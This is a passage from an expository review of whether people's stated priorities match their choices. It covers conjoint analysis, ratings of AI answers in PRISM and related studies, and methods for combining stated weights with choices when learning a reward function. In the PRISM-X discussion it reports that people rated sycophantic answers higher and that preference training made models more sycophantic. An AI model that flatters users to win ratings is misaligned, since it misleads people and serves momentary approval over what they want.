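Farber's analysis of the choices may be unreliable. Farber had about a quarter as many choices per person as Morris and colleagues, whose simulations indicated that they needed a large number to measure individual weights accurately. Farber also couldn't identify a systematic strategy for 53.8% of participants. The attribute that seemed most important to these participants may reflect little more than which pairs they happened to see.

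But this can't be the whole explanation. If the people without an identifiable strategy matched only by chance, the others must have matched about 15% of the time, which is still very low. Twenty-seven choices should also be enough to identify someone who always picks the food with less sugar if the attributes vary independently, because each of the other eight attributes would then favour the same food only about half the time. But if foods with more sugar also tended to have more calories, the analysis could easily have confused the two.

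The ranking and the choices may also have measured different things. A person who ranks taste first may be describing what she wants from food in general, while the pairs in the study differed more in price or nutrition. That would be the same problem as asking how much rent matters across a whole city and then offering flats whose rents differ by $200. Farber's explanation is that food choices are more complex than choices in other areas. That is possible, but a comparison between studies with such different methods can't establish it.

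A single student thesis shouldn't outweigh three larger sets of choices, analysed with a method that had worked on simulated people. But the thesis is a reason not to assume that people who can describe how they choose a home can also describe how they choose lunch. A researcher could test this by giving the same people 100 choices of each kind, with attributes that vary independently, and asking them about both in the same words.

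## Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

In the study by Morris and colleagues, a table showed how each home scored on nine attributes. But when people say what they want from an AI system, they tend to name qualities such as helpfulness or safety, which have no obvious unit. Researchers have to decide how to measure such qualities before they can compare people's stated priorities with their choices, and their conclusions can depend heavily on the measure they use.

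### Sliders first, then conversations

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who then talked to 21 language models in November and December 2023. Participants first used sliders to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The seven statements relevant here concerned factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, the range of viewpoints in an answer, and its fit with the person's own values. The software recorded each response as a number from 0 to 100 but didn't display it.

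Most participants then had six conversations on topics they chose. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. After the conversation, they rated how well their favourite first answer had done on each of the seven attributes and how much each attribute had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues noticed that both sets of attribute ratings correlated only weakly with the priorities people had stated at the start.

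In the working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) investigate why by analysing 29,347 ratings that 1,396 of the participants gave to opening answers.

As usual with direct ratings, people rated nearly everything as important on the sliders. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, and only fit with personal values, at 54.2, was near the middle. Chen and colleagues therefore converted the ratings into relative priorities. From each rating, they subtracted the person's average across the seven attributes, then divided by that person's standard deviation, so a score of 1 means an attribute is one standard deviation above the person's own average. They had to drop 33 people who gave all seven attributes the same rating.

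The sliders also don't specify a range. If all four answers are harmless, someone's priority for safety can't affect their ratings, as with the renter who puts fire safety first.

### Comparing answers to the same message

Some people rate generously, and some messages are hard to answer well. Chen and colleagues remove both influences by comparing only answers to the same message from the same person. Their model is

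rating = c + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + e

Here c is a constant for the conversation, the x's are 12 features of the text, m is a constant for the language model that wrote the answer, p is a constant for the answer's position on the screen, and e is error. If one person rates two answers 90 and 70, and another rates two answers 50 and 30, the two conversations provide the same information, a gap of 20 points, because c accounts for each conversation's general level. Likewise, m accounts for each language model's general level, so a feature isn't credited with higher ratings just because it is common in the best models' answers.

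Seven of the features are *text proxies*, simple calculations meant to stand in for the seven attributes in the survey. For example, the safety proxy counts phrases such as "be careful" and "seek professional help". The other five features have no counterpart in the survey. The table shows six of the twelve features, with the difference in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

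| Text feature | Matching survey attribute | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | 0.05 |

Length has the largest weight, although the survey had no question about it. Together, the five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven text proxies.

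These answers were very short, however. The researchers who built the dataset had told the models to use no more than 50 words, and the median answer had 57. Someone who prefers 70 words to 35 may want the question answered properly, and might still hate a 700-word reply. The weight on length isn't a fixed part of anyone's taste either, since it rose when people wrote longer messages or chose controversial topics.

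People can truthfully say they want informative answers and still prefer longer ones. Participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. Readers can't observe informativeness directly, so they may judge it partly by length. Longer answers may also contain more information.

### Three measures of the same attribute

To find out whether stated priorities matched the ratings, Chen and colleagues let the weight of each attribute vary with the priority a person had given it:

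weight of attribute k for person i = βₖ + γₖ × (person i's priority for k)

If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. For helpfulness, it was 0.69. A person with an average priority for helpfulness gave about 3.7 extra points for a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity to her message, and a person whose priority was one standard deviation higher gave about 4.4. But this estimate of γ was the largest of the seven, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing multiple attributes.

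The average γ across the seven text proxies was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08. On this measure, stated priorities had no detectable effect on what people rewarded.

The mismatch between participants' stated priorities and their ratings may come from the proxies rather than the participants. People did not find answers with more caution phrases safer. The proxy for factuality, which counts numbers and capitalized words, was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. Only the proxies for fluency and viewpoints were clearly related to the perceptions they were supposed to represent, and even those relationships were weak. This makes the proxies a poor test of stated priorities, just as counting the word "peaceful" in each listing would be a poor test of whether the flat-hunter wanted a quiet flat.

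Chen and colleagues tried two other measures. The first combines all 12 text features into one score for each attribute, giving the most weight to the features that best predict how people perceive that attribute. The factuality score, for instance, can use length as well as numbers and capitalized words.

The second measure is based on other people's opinions of the model that wrote an answer, not on the text of the answer. The researchers split the participants at random into two halves. For each model, they averaged how safe one half had found its answers. They then tested whether people in the other half who prioritized safety gave higher ratings to the models found safer, and did the same for the other attributes. Because people who care about safety may see more of it, they also removed the part of each perception that the person's own priorities could predict.

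| How the attribute is measured | Average effect of stated priorities (γ) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Combination of text features | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

These figures come from a joint model that includes all three measures, which is why the figure for text proxies is 0.00 instead of 0.09. When other people's perceptions were the measure, people did reward the attributes they had said they valued. The effect was clearest for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43). It was not detectable for fit with personal values (0.17), probably because strangers' opinions can't show whether an answer fits a particular person's values.

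Chen and colleagues tested whether the result reflected perceptions of specific attributes, such as safety or fluency, or only a general impression that good models are better on every attribute. They mismatched the attributes, for example by pairing people's priority for one attribute with perceptions of another. The average effect fell from 0.93 (in a model without the other two measures) to −0.06, so priorities matched perceptions of the specific attribute.

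The effect is still small in practice. The 0.85 applies when a model is better on one attribute and the same on the other six. Models rarely differed much in that way, because perceptions of the seven attributes had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models.

### Poor insight or poor measurement?

Stated priorities predicted ratings better when the measures of the attributes were closer to what people perceive. This improvement is expected if poor measurement explains the weak link, but if people don't know what they value, their stated priorities should fail to predict their ratings however well researchers measure the attributes. The result for text proxies is therefore poor evidence that people lack self-insight.

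These results do not establish that the participants had good self-insight. Opinions averaged over many people contain less random error than a count of phrases in one short answer, which alone could strengthen the link. The perceptions also came only from people who had picked the model's answer as their favourite, so they leave out everyone who disliked it. The combined text score should in principle have been the fairest test, since it varies from answer to answer as the proxies do. But it predicted perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12, and its result was not reliably different from either of the others.

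Chen and colleagues wrote an analysis plan before estimating their main results but did not register it publicly. The plan included the test of text proxies and, as a secondary check, the use of other people's perceptions. They later added the comparison of the three measures and the analyses of written requests and individual weights, so those results need confirmation with new data.

A better test would have independent judges score every answer for accuracy, safety and other attributes, without seeing the participants' ratings or priorities. If participants who prioritized accuracy still didn't give higher ratings to the answers the judges found most accurate, poor insight would be a much more convincing explanation.

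### Asking for shorter answers

After each conversation, participants also wrote a few sentences about what had been good, bad or missing. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests about length in these comments. They detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%.

These requests predicted how much weight people gave to length. For each conversation, the researchers took the share of the person's *other* conversations with requests for shorter answers and subtracted the share with requests for longer ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference lowered the weight on length by 0.78 points. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a weight about 6 points lower than someone who made no requests about length, enough to cancel the average weight of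 5.56. The relationship was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only requests from *earlier* conversations, so people weren't just describing ratings they had already given.

Oddly, requests had no detectable relationship with the weight on length in the same conversation. This may be partly because the written feedback covered the whole conversation, while the ratings in this analysis covered only the opening answers.

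The rules for finding requests were crude. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about three-quarters of the requests the rules identified were genuine, but that the rules missed roughly four out of five genuine requests. For example, someone who writes "I'd have liked a few more examples" is asking for a longer answer without mentioning length, and the rules could miss that.

People's relative priorities for the seven attributes did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length. This comparison can't establish that concrete questions work better than abstract ones, because only the requests were about length, and people made them after seeing some answers. To test the effect of concreteness, a researcher would have to ask about the same quality in both ways at the same time, for example with "How important is it that answers are concise?" and "Would you prefer 50 words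 or 150?"

The third kind of self-report was the reasons people gave for preferring an answer. The more strongly people cited factuality as a reason for choosing an answer, the more factual they tended to rate it, and the same was true of the other attributes. The standardized association between reasons and perceived performance was 0.55, compared with about 0.03 between reasons and the matching text feature. So we can learn from the reasons what people thought of an answer, but little about which features of the text gave them that impression. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people can report an evaluation without knowing what caused it. But participants rated performance and reasons one after the other in nearly the same words, which probably made the two agree more closely.

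### What six conversations show about one person

Even if asking people about abstract attributes reveals little about what they reward, inferring each person's weights from her ratings is nearly impossible with so little data.

People seemed to differ in lasting ways. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads her ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and Chen and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The estimate of 0.17 relies on the model's statistical assumptions. A method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to rule out zero variation between people.

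But the researchers couldn't reliably identify those people. When they split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. The differences could still be real. Three conversations contain so little information that the correlation for length was only 0.044 even in simulated data with real differences of the estimated size.

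By a rough calculation, if three conversations give a reliability of 0.044, six would give about 0.08. Hierarchical estimation would then give the person's own ratings only 8% of the weight and the group average 92%. An even split would take about 65 conversations. With six, even if everyone could state their own weight on length perfectly, the correlation between stated and inferred weights across people would be only about 0.29, the square root of the six-conversation reliability.

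Chen and colleagues tested whether information about a person helps predict which answers she will prefer. They started with a model that used the same weights for everyone, which ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. They then added different kinds of information about each person and predicted her choices in conversations not used to estimate her preferences.

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
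|---|---|
| Written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Stated priorities, with other people's perceptions | +0.02 |
| Weights inferred from the person's own ratings | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| *No personal information, but a better model of everyone's ratings* | +1.11 |

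A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one extra correct prediction in 770. The better general model, which could capture more complicated relationships between features and ratings, gained about one in 90. Neither stated nor inferred weights helped much here, so the results give no reason to prefer either.

Averages like these could hide larger benefits for a minority. At least 69% of participants made no detectable request about length, so their feedback contained no usable information about the length they wanted. Feedback might be quite useful for someone who has complained three times that answers are too long, but Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for such people.

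### Sixty readers and a hundred choices each

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected far more choices from each person. They asked 60 readers about their habits, favourite genres and reasons for reading, and had them rate the importance of 12 qualities of a text, such as rich characters and original style. Each reader then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from sources including old novels, poetry and AI-generated stories.

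In the main comparison, a language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy, while no method that used the questionnaire did better than about 63%. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences had limited value. They suggest that the questions may have missed something, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how answers relate to choices, or that the answers may contain contradictory or unhelpful information.

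However, the 75.8% is probably too high. The researchers saved ten versions of each trained model and reported the one that did best on the test choices. With only ten test choices at a time, a version will often score best by luck. If the true accuracy were 62% and the ten versions varied as much as three independent attempts would, the best would score about 75% on average.

Comparing methods that didn't select a winner this way gives a different picture.

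| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 choices | Logistic regression | 62% |
| 90 choices, summarized as a written profile | Prompted language model | 61% |
| Questionnaire and demographics | Prompted language model | 61% |
| Five choices | Prompted language model | About 56% |

On these figures, the questionnaire was about as useful as 90 choices. But neither may have added much to a general sense of what people like. When Chung and colleagues gave a language model no information about the readers, it predicted the majority choice of three readers about 68% of the time. The readers often disagreed, and by a rough calculation the majority would match any one reader's choice only about 78% of the time. The same predictions would therefore match an individual's choice about 60% of the time. The questionnaire may have improved on that by one percentage point.

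The questionnaire also has the problem that Chen and colleagues identified in the PRISM sliders. A reader who says she values "original style" may know exactly what she means, but a computer has to predict which of two passages she would find more original. If the prediction is wrong, her answer will look useless even if it was accurate.

### The same people two years later

Predicting people's ratings is only a step towards giving them answers they like. In 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants returned to try models that had learned from their earlier ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Llama, an openly available language model. The first was the generic version, and the second had extra training on everybody's PRISM ratings. The third had the same kind of training but also learned a separate code for each person from that person's own ratings. The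 fourth had no extra training but was given a written description of the user in its instructions.

Everyone talked to all four versions without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each version gave the favourite opening answer, and how its average rating after the full conversation compared with the generic version's.

| Version | Favourite opening answer | Rating compared with generic |
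|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings plus a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's ratings produced three-quarters of the 5.8-point gain, and the personal code added only about 1.5 points. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a few conversations are more useful for learning about people in general than about any one person. The pooled training may already have been somewhat personal, since people who ask about different things may want different kinds of answers.

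The poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence against stated preferences. Half of these participants got a version given only their demographics. The other half got one given a summary that mixed their demographics and stated preferences with their past conversations and ratings, so the experiment never tested stated preferences alone. The versions with descriptions also wrote the shortest opening answers, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic version and 355 for the two with extra training. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the versions with descriptions were no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice. Kirk and colleagues also used fairly small models and did not optimize the instructions, and they expect descriptions to work better with the most capable models.

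An extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied the odds that people would choose it by about 1.6. The preference for longer answers appeared again two years later, with different models. But 306 characters is only about 50 words, so this is more evidence about very short answers.

People also gave higher ratings to sycophantic answers, which they may not want in the long run. Kirk and colleagues had another language model grade the answers for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, on a ten-point scale. Each extra point went with a rating about 2.3 points higher, even among answers of similar length, and the extra training made the models more sycophantic. None of the seven PRISM sliders covered flattery. If someone objects to flattery in principle but enjoys it in practice, her stated and inferred weights would conflict, and better measurement wouldn't remove the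 conflict.

The participants' stated preferences were fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, people can easily agree with their own words, and 47% edited the statement, mostly in small ways. Participants were more comfortable with systems that ask for preferences or ratings than with systems that infer preferences from chat history or personality, so asking may be worthwhile even if it improves predictions only slightly.

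### How much of a shared preference fits into written criteria

All these studies examine whether people describe their own priorities accurately. How much of a preference anyone can put into words is a separate question, because even a perfectly self-aware reader might be unable to write down everything that makes a story good.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with records of what people had already rewarded, such as accepted academic papers, prize-winning stories and popular jokes. The records cover 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. Algorithms searched the texts for criteria that predicted success, such as whether a paper compares its method with appropriate alternatives. Nobody asked the editors, judges or voters what they were looking for. Programs scored the texts on criteria that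 a program can check, and language models scored them on the rest.

The researchers then compared two predictions of which texts had succeeded, one based only on the criteria scores and one from a language model trained on the texts themselves, which could pick up patterns that none of the criteria described. The difference in accuracy is the *articulability gap*, the part of a predictable preference that the written criteria miss.

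The criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. A list of criteria can therefore explain much of the preference, but it leaves out more in fields where originality and style matter a lot. Human annotators who examined the gaps pointed to work that was novel, surprising or clearly written.

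The gap could also arise because the algorithms overlooked some criteria. To estimate how much the algorithms had missed, Spangher and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals in a new catch already have tags from earlier catches, probably few are left to find. Similarly, if most of the criteria found in the last round of searches had already turned up in earlier rounds, the criteria still missing are unlikely to close the gap. The calculation assumes that the searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first, but it allows for a few exceptions.

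Spangher and colleagues also tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of day a joke was posted, that could have inflated the full model's performance. They still don't claim that the remaining gap is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't express. A language model might misapply a criterion that an experienced editor would apply well, so the gap may partly reflect the model's poor judgement.

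The percentages apply only to preferences that people share. If one editor loves stories about the sea and her colleagues don't, the study treats her taste as part of the noise. Gaps tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in the judgement. That might mean one person's taste is easier to put into words than a crowd's, but testing it would require many choices from each person and each person's own written list of criteria.

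## Using people's answers when learning a reward function

Even if people can put only part of a preference into words, that part may help a developer who has few observed choices to learn from. Suppose the flat-hunter says, "Floor area matters to me. I want more of it, it comes after rent, and I'd give it 30 points." She has told the developer that floor area belongs in the reward function, and she has given the direction of its effect, its rank and its weight. She is wrong about the 30 points but right about the rest, so it would be a mistake to accept or reject her answer as a whole.

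### What each part of an answer is worth

The most useful question to ask people is probably whether a feature belongs in the model, because even a large number of choices can't give a weight to a feature that the model leaves out. When flats near the flat-hunter's office were noisy and the model had no noise feature, her commute coefficient came out at −0.03 instead of −0.05. With that coefficient, a saved minute is worth $6 of rent. If a quiet flat comes up that is 20 minutes closer to work and costs $150 more, a system that maximizes the learned reward will reject it, although the shorter commute is worth $200 to her. The error does the most damage with options unlike those she has already seen, and a system that searches widely for the highest reward is likely to find such options.

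An irrelevant feature can do similar damage if it takes the place of a relevant one. Suppose the flat-hunter doesn't care about balconies, but flats with balconies are on average 8 square metres larger. A model that includes balconies but not floor area will value a balcony at about $80 a month, so the system will pay extra for one even when two flats are the same size. If the model includes both features, her choices can show that only floor area matters to her, as long as she sees some large flats without balconies and some small ones with them. Including an unnecessary feature therefore usually makes the estimates somewhat less precise, which more choices can fix, but they can't make up for leaving out a relevant feature.

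The direction of a preference is easier to get right than its strength, and knowing the direction alone still helps. Green and Srinivasan describe a 1983 study in which researchers forced part-worths to follow obvious directions, such as a preference for lower costs and better service, and predicted significantly more first choices correctly. *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into the Analysis of Conjoint Studies* also reports better predictions from adding known orderings of levels, though these orderings come from what researchers already know, such as that people would rather pay less. But later choices can't reverse a forced direction. If a renter says she wants a high floor and then keeps choosing low ones because the lifts break down, her estimated weight for height can't fall below zero, however many low flats she picks. Some features, such as a bedroom's temperature, have no single direction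 because they can be too low or too high.

A wrong rank has a similar effect. If the flat-hunter ranked the commute above rent and the analyst enforced that order, the best-fitting weights would typically end up equal, and a minute less commuting would seem worth $15 of rent instead of $10. A numerical weight requires the most self-knowledge and, because of range neglect, the most careful question. A wrong weight distorts every trade-off that involves the feature.

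### Fixed weights, filters and priors

A developer can put the answers into the reward function as fixed weights, as the self-explicated method does, but then choices can't correct them. The developer can instead use the answers to select which features enter the model and estimate the weights from choices, which leaves fewer weights to estimate. But the model then gives any unmentioned feature a weight of exactly zero, when the person may just not have thought of it.

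A *prior* is a provisional estimate with a measure of its uncertainty, and choices can revise it. In an invented example, a renter gives rent a weight of 30, and answers like hers have a standard deviation of 15 around the true weight. The estimate from a model fitted to her choices is 45, with a standard deviation of 20. A developer can combine the two with the formula for hierarchical estimation, using the stated weight in place of the group average. The variance of the stated weight is V = 15² = 225, and the variance of the estimate from her choices is s² = 20² = 400, so c = V / (V + s²) = 0.36. The combined weight is 0.36 × 45 + 0.64 × 30 = 35.4, and its standard deviation is 12, lower than that of either source. With ten times as many choices, s² falls to 40 and c rises to 0.85, so the combined weight becomes 42.7, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

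The formula assumes that neither source is biased. If renters whose true weight is 45 typically say 30, the first estimate is almost 10 points too low.

It also assumes that the two errors are independent. They won't be if the renter states her weights just after choosing and adjusts them to justify her choices, or if she misreads a listing in the same way both times. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the standard deviation of the first combined estimate would be 14.6 instead of 12. Adding the choices would have made the estimate barely more precise than the stated weight alone, but the developer would think they had helped a lot.

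#### Correcting the answers first

A developer can estimate the bias with a *calibration sample*, a group of people who answer the same question about the same ranges and also make enough choices for each person's weights to be inferred precisely. Suppose those who give rent 30 points have inferred weights that average 35, with a standard deviation of 13. Some of that spread is error in the inferred weights, which have standard errors of 5. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of √(13² − 5²), or 12. If a new renter says 30, the developer should therefore enter 35 in the formula, with a standard deviation of 12. Combining this with the estimate of 45 from her choices gives 37.6.

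Market researchers have corrected survey choices in a similar way. In *Reality Check*, Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2008) combined hypothetical choices between minivans with market data. Their model predicted held-out market choices better than a model based on the survey alone. Their correction compares hypothetical choices with real ones, so it doesn't show how well stated weights can be corrected.

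Calibration works only if the new people resemble the sample and answer the same question. It also takes the choices as the standard, so if the choices in the sample reflect haste or flattery, the calibrated weights will too.

### Hybrid conjoint models

Market researchers were combining stated weights with reactions to whole options by 1981. In *hybrid conjoint analysis*, as Green and Srinivasan describe it, each respondent completes a self-explicated survey and then evaluates a few complete products, perhaps three to nine, from a master set of 64 to 81. Different respondents see different products, so each market segment covers the full set. A regression relates these evaluations to scores calculated from the survey answers and estimates adjustments to the part-worths for the whole segment.

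These adjustments serve much the same purpose as a calibration sample. If most renters give floor area too many points, their evaluations of complete flats will show it, and the regression will reduce the part-worths for floor area. But everyone in the segment gets the same adjustment, so the estimate for a renter who gave floor area too few points will fall even further below her true weight.

Hybrid models predicted better than stated weights alone in six of the seven comparisons that Green and Srinivasan list, but full-profile conjoint analysis beat the hybrid in five of the seven. Hybrid models therefore seem most useful when a study has too many attributes for one person to evaluate all the products that a full-profile study needs. *Individualized Hybrid Models for Conjoint Analysis*, for example, compares four versions of the hybrid model in an industry study with 15 attributes.

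Adaptive conjoint analysis is closer to the invented example, because it revises each person's own answers, but it has a poorer record. Green and Srinivasan cite a 1990 study in which stated weights alone predicted better than the adaptive method and took much less time to collect. In theory, extra data shouldn't make predictions worse, but they can if the comparisons are noisier than the program assumes, because the program then revises good answers too much. The standard deviations in the formula so need to be set as carefully as the weights. *Combining self-explicated priors with conjoint data using Bayesian regression* (1995) puts the idea of revising people's answers into explicitly Bayesian form.

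### Asking for the reason behind a choice

Researchers in robotics have mostly asked about features one choice at a time. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways a simulated car could drive and asked which they preferred. They then asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for the preference. Their model assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

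P(naming feature f) = exp(β × contribution of f) / (sum of exp(β × contribution) over all features)

A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two options on that feature. β measures how accurately people answer. For flats A and B, rent and the commute each contribute 1 and floor area contributes 0.25. With β at 1, the flat-hunter would name rent 40% of the time, the commute 40% and floor area 19%. If floor area had twice the weight, she would name it 23% of the time. So if she names floor area, the estimate of its weight should rise only slightly.

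One advantage of this question is that the two options determine which differences she has to think about. But if she names floor area because it tipped her choice between A and B, her answer will lead the model to overestimate how much floor area matters to her.

Ten people trained the car both ways, with 20 questions of each kind. In new driving situations, 74% of the time they preferred the version that had learned from their reasons as well as their choices. Some of the benefit may have come from easier comparisons. In a pilot study, people chose more consistently when Basu and colleagues also asked for a reason, possibly because the algorithm then selected pairs that differed on only a few features. Simulations also suggested that letting people answer "I don't know" helps.

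Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from what people leave out. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only colour and shape, their algorithm infers that the other features didn't matter. It creates new training examples by swapping those features between the mushrooms and keeping the preference the same. With six unmentioned features, there are 63 possible combinations of swaps, so one answer can produce a lot of data.

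If a person's stated reason is incomplete, the algorithm can generate wrong examples just as quickly. Suppose the flat-hunter prefers a $1,000 flat 20 minutes from work to a $1,100 flat 40 minutes away, and says, "It's cheaper." That is true, but she also cares about the commute. If the algorithm swaps the commutes, it will record that she prefers $1,000 and 40 minutes to $1,100 and 20 minutes, when she actually prefers the second. If the commute is one of six unmentioned features, 32 of the 63 new examples will have the commutes swapped.

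In a test with 36 people, the method learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered. But Peng and colleagues gave participants the reward function and trained them to apply it, so the results show that people can communicate weights they were given and leave open whether people know their own.

### Letting people define a feature

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, ask people how a feature works instead of how much it matters. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters if the stove is hot but not if it is off. People see two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or that there is no difference. The algorithm uses these answers to learn a *calibrated feature*, a version of the original feature that changes with the context. It then learns the weights from ordinary preferences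 between whole situations.

The method could help if the flat-hunter minds a long commute less when she has room for a desk, because a calibrated commute feature could give each minute of travel less weight when the flat is large.

With simulated users, the method needed about a tenth as many preference comparisons as the other methods to reach the same accuracy. This excludes the 100 to 300 comparisons each method had already used to learn its features. In a study with 12 people, ratings of how well the robot had captured their preferences improved as it learned from more answers, but levelled off between 50 and 100 comparisons per feature. Participants also differed in their preferences. For example, six had broadly the same preference for distance from a person, while the other six had five variations of it.

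None of these robotics studies tests whether people's own numerical weights predict choices held out from training. Chen and colleagues come closer. They analysed ratings of AI answers and found that adding people's stated priorities hardly changed predictive accuracy. But those priorities came from abstract questions that gave no attribute ranges, so stated weights from better questions might still help.

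### Checking the answers

A developer can combine the safeguards from these studies into one procedure.

1. Name concrete features. "Minutes from door to desk" is better than "convenience". Before showing the list, let the person say in her own words what she would look for, in case something is missing.
2. State the range of each feature, using the options that the system will really choose between.
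3. Ask which features matter and in which direction, then ask her to trade specific improvements off against each other. Do this before she sees any complete options, and let her say that she doesn't know.
4. Collect choices that separate the features, especially ones on which her stated weights and other plausible weights disagree.
5. Hold some choices back and use them to compare her stated weights, the weights fitted to her other choices, the combination of the two, and equal weights.
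6. Show her any conflict that remains, with examples, and ask which side she stands by.

Telling the flat-hunter's stated weights from her true ones would take thousands of choices between random pairs of flats, but far fewer between well-chosen pairs. Suppose she chooses between flats of 40 and 60 square metres with the same commute, and the larger one costs $300 more. Her true weights imply that she'll take the larger flat 38% of the time, while her stated weights imply 68% if she is equally sensitive to rent. In 20 choices like this, she would take the larger flat about 8 times under her true weights and about 14 times under her stated ones.

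The held-out test should include some repeated choices, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answer to the same kidney scenario about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often in harder scenarios. If the combined weights predict no better than weights learned from choices alone, the developer can drop the respondent's numbers and still use her list of features and their directions.

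To show the flat-hunter a conflict, an analyst might say, "Your points suggest you would pay $22.50 a month for an extra square metre, but you usually turned it down at $15. Which is closer to what you want?" She may realize that her points overstated how much she values space. She may also say that the larger flats were all on the ground floor, which would reveal a missing feature. The analyst should test any revised weights on fresh choices, since the flat-hunter might have changed her answer only to seem consistent.

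### When a person rejects what her choices reveal

Using a person's stated weight as a prior means treating it as an estimate of the weight behind her choices, so enough choices will always override it. That is reasonable if she was trying to describe herself, but not if she was giving an instruction.

Suppose another renter's choices show that she avoids neighbourhoods with many immigrants. When the analyst points this out, she is dismayed and says that the number of immigrants should have no weight. That zero is her view of what should matter, not a prediction of her behaviour, so even a thousand more choices like these would be no reason to raise it.

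To carry out her instruction, the analyst should keep the feature in the model while estimating the weights and set its weight to zero only when scoring flats. If the model omits the feature and the neighbourhoods she avoids also have fewer parks, the estimated weight on parks will include some of the feature's effect, and the system will keep steering her away from the same places.

The same applies to someone who enjoys flattery from an AI system but doesn't want it. Her ratings are good evidence of what pleases her at the time, but she is entitled to ask for something else. Her stated weight should count most when she knew the attributes' ranges, has seen which options she would give up, and gives the same answer on another day.

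Not every objection should be treated this way. An MBA student who insists that salary barely matters to him may only be embarrassed to admit that it does, and a job-search system that relied on his answer would then serve him badly. Stated criteria can also hide a bias, as they did when people gave more importance to whatever qualification the male candidate for police chief had. An analyst can check stated weights by showing the person what the system recommends under them, and should ask her again if she keeps rejecting the recommendations for the same reason.

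Choices alone can't show whether an AI system should follow a change in how people choose. In the kidney study, people with consistent answers came to rely more on their most important attribute in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be a sign of fatigue, which the system should ignore, or of a view that had become clearer with practice, which it should follow. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and suggest pointing out the conflicts to some of the people whose answers are inconsistent.

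The renter's authority is also greatest over decisions that mainly affect her. A reward function that helps decide who gets a kidney mainly affects the patients. A participant who has thought carefully about how much past crimes should count can settle what she believes, but not what the hospital should do.
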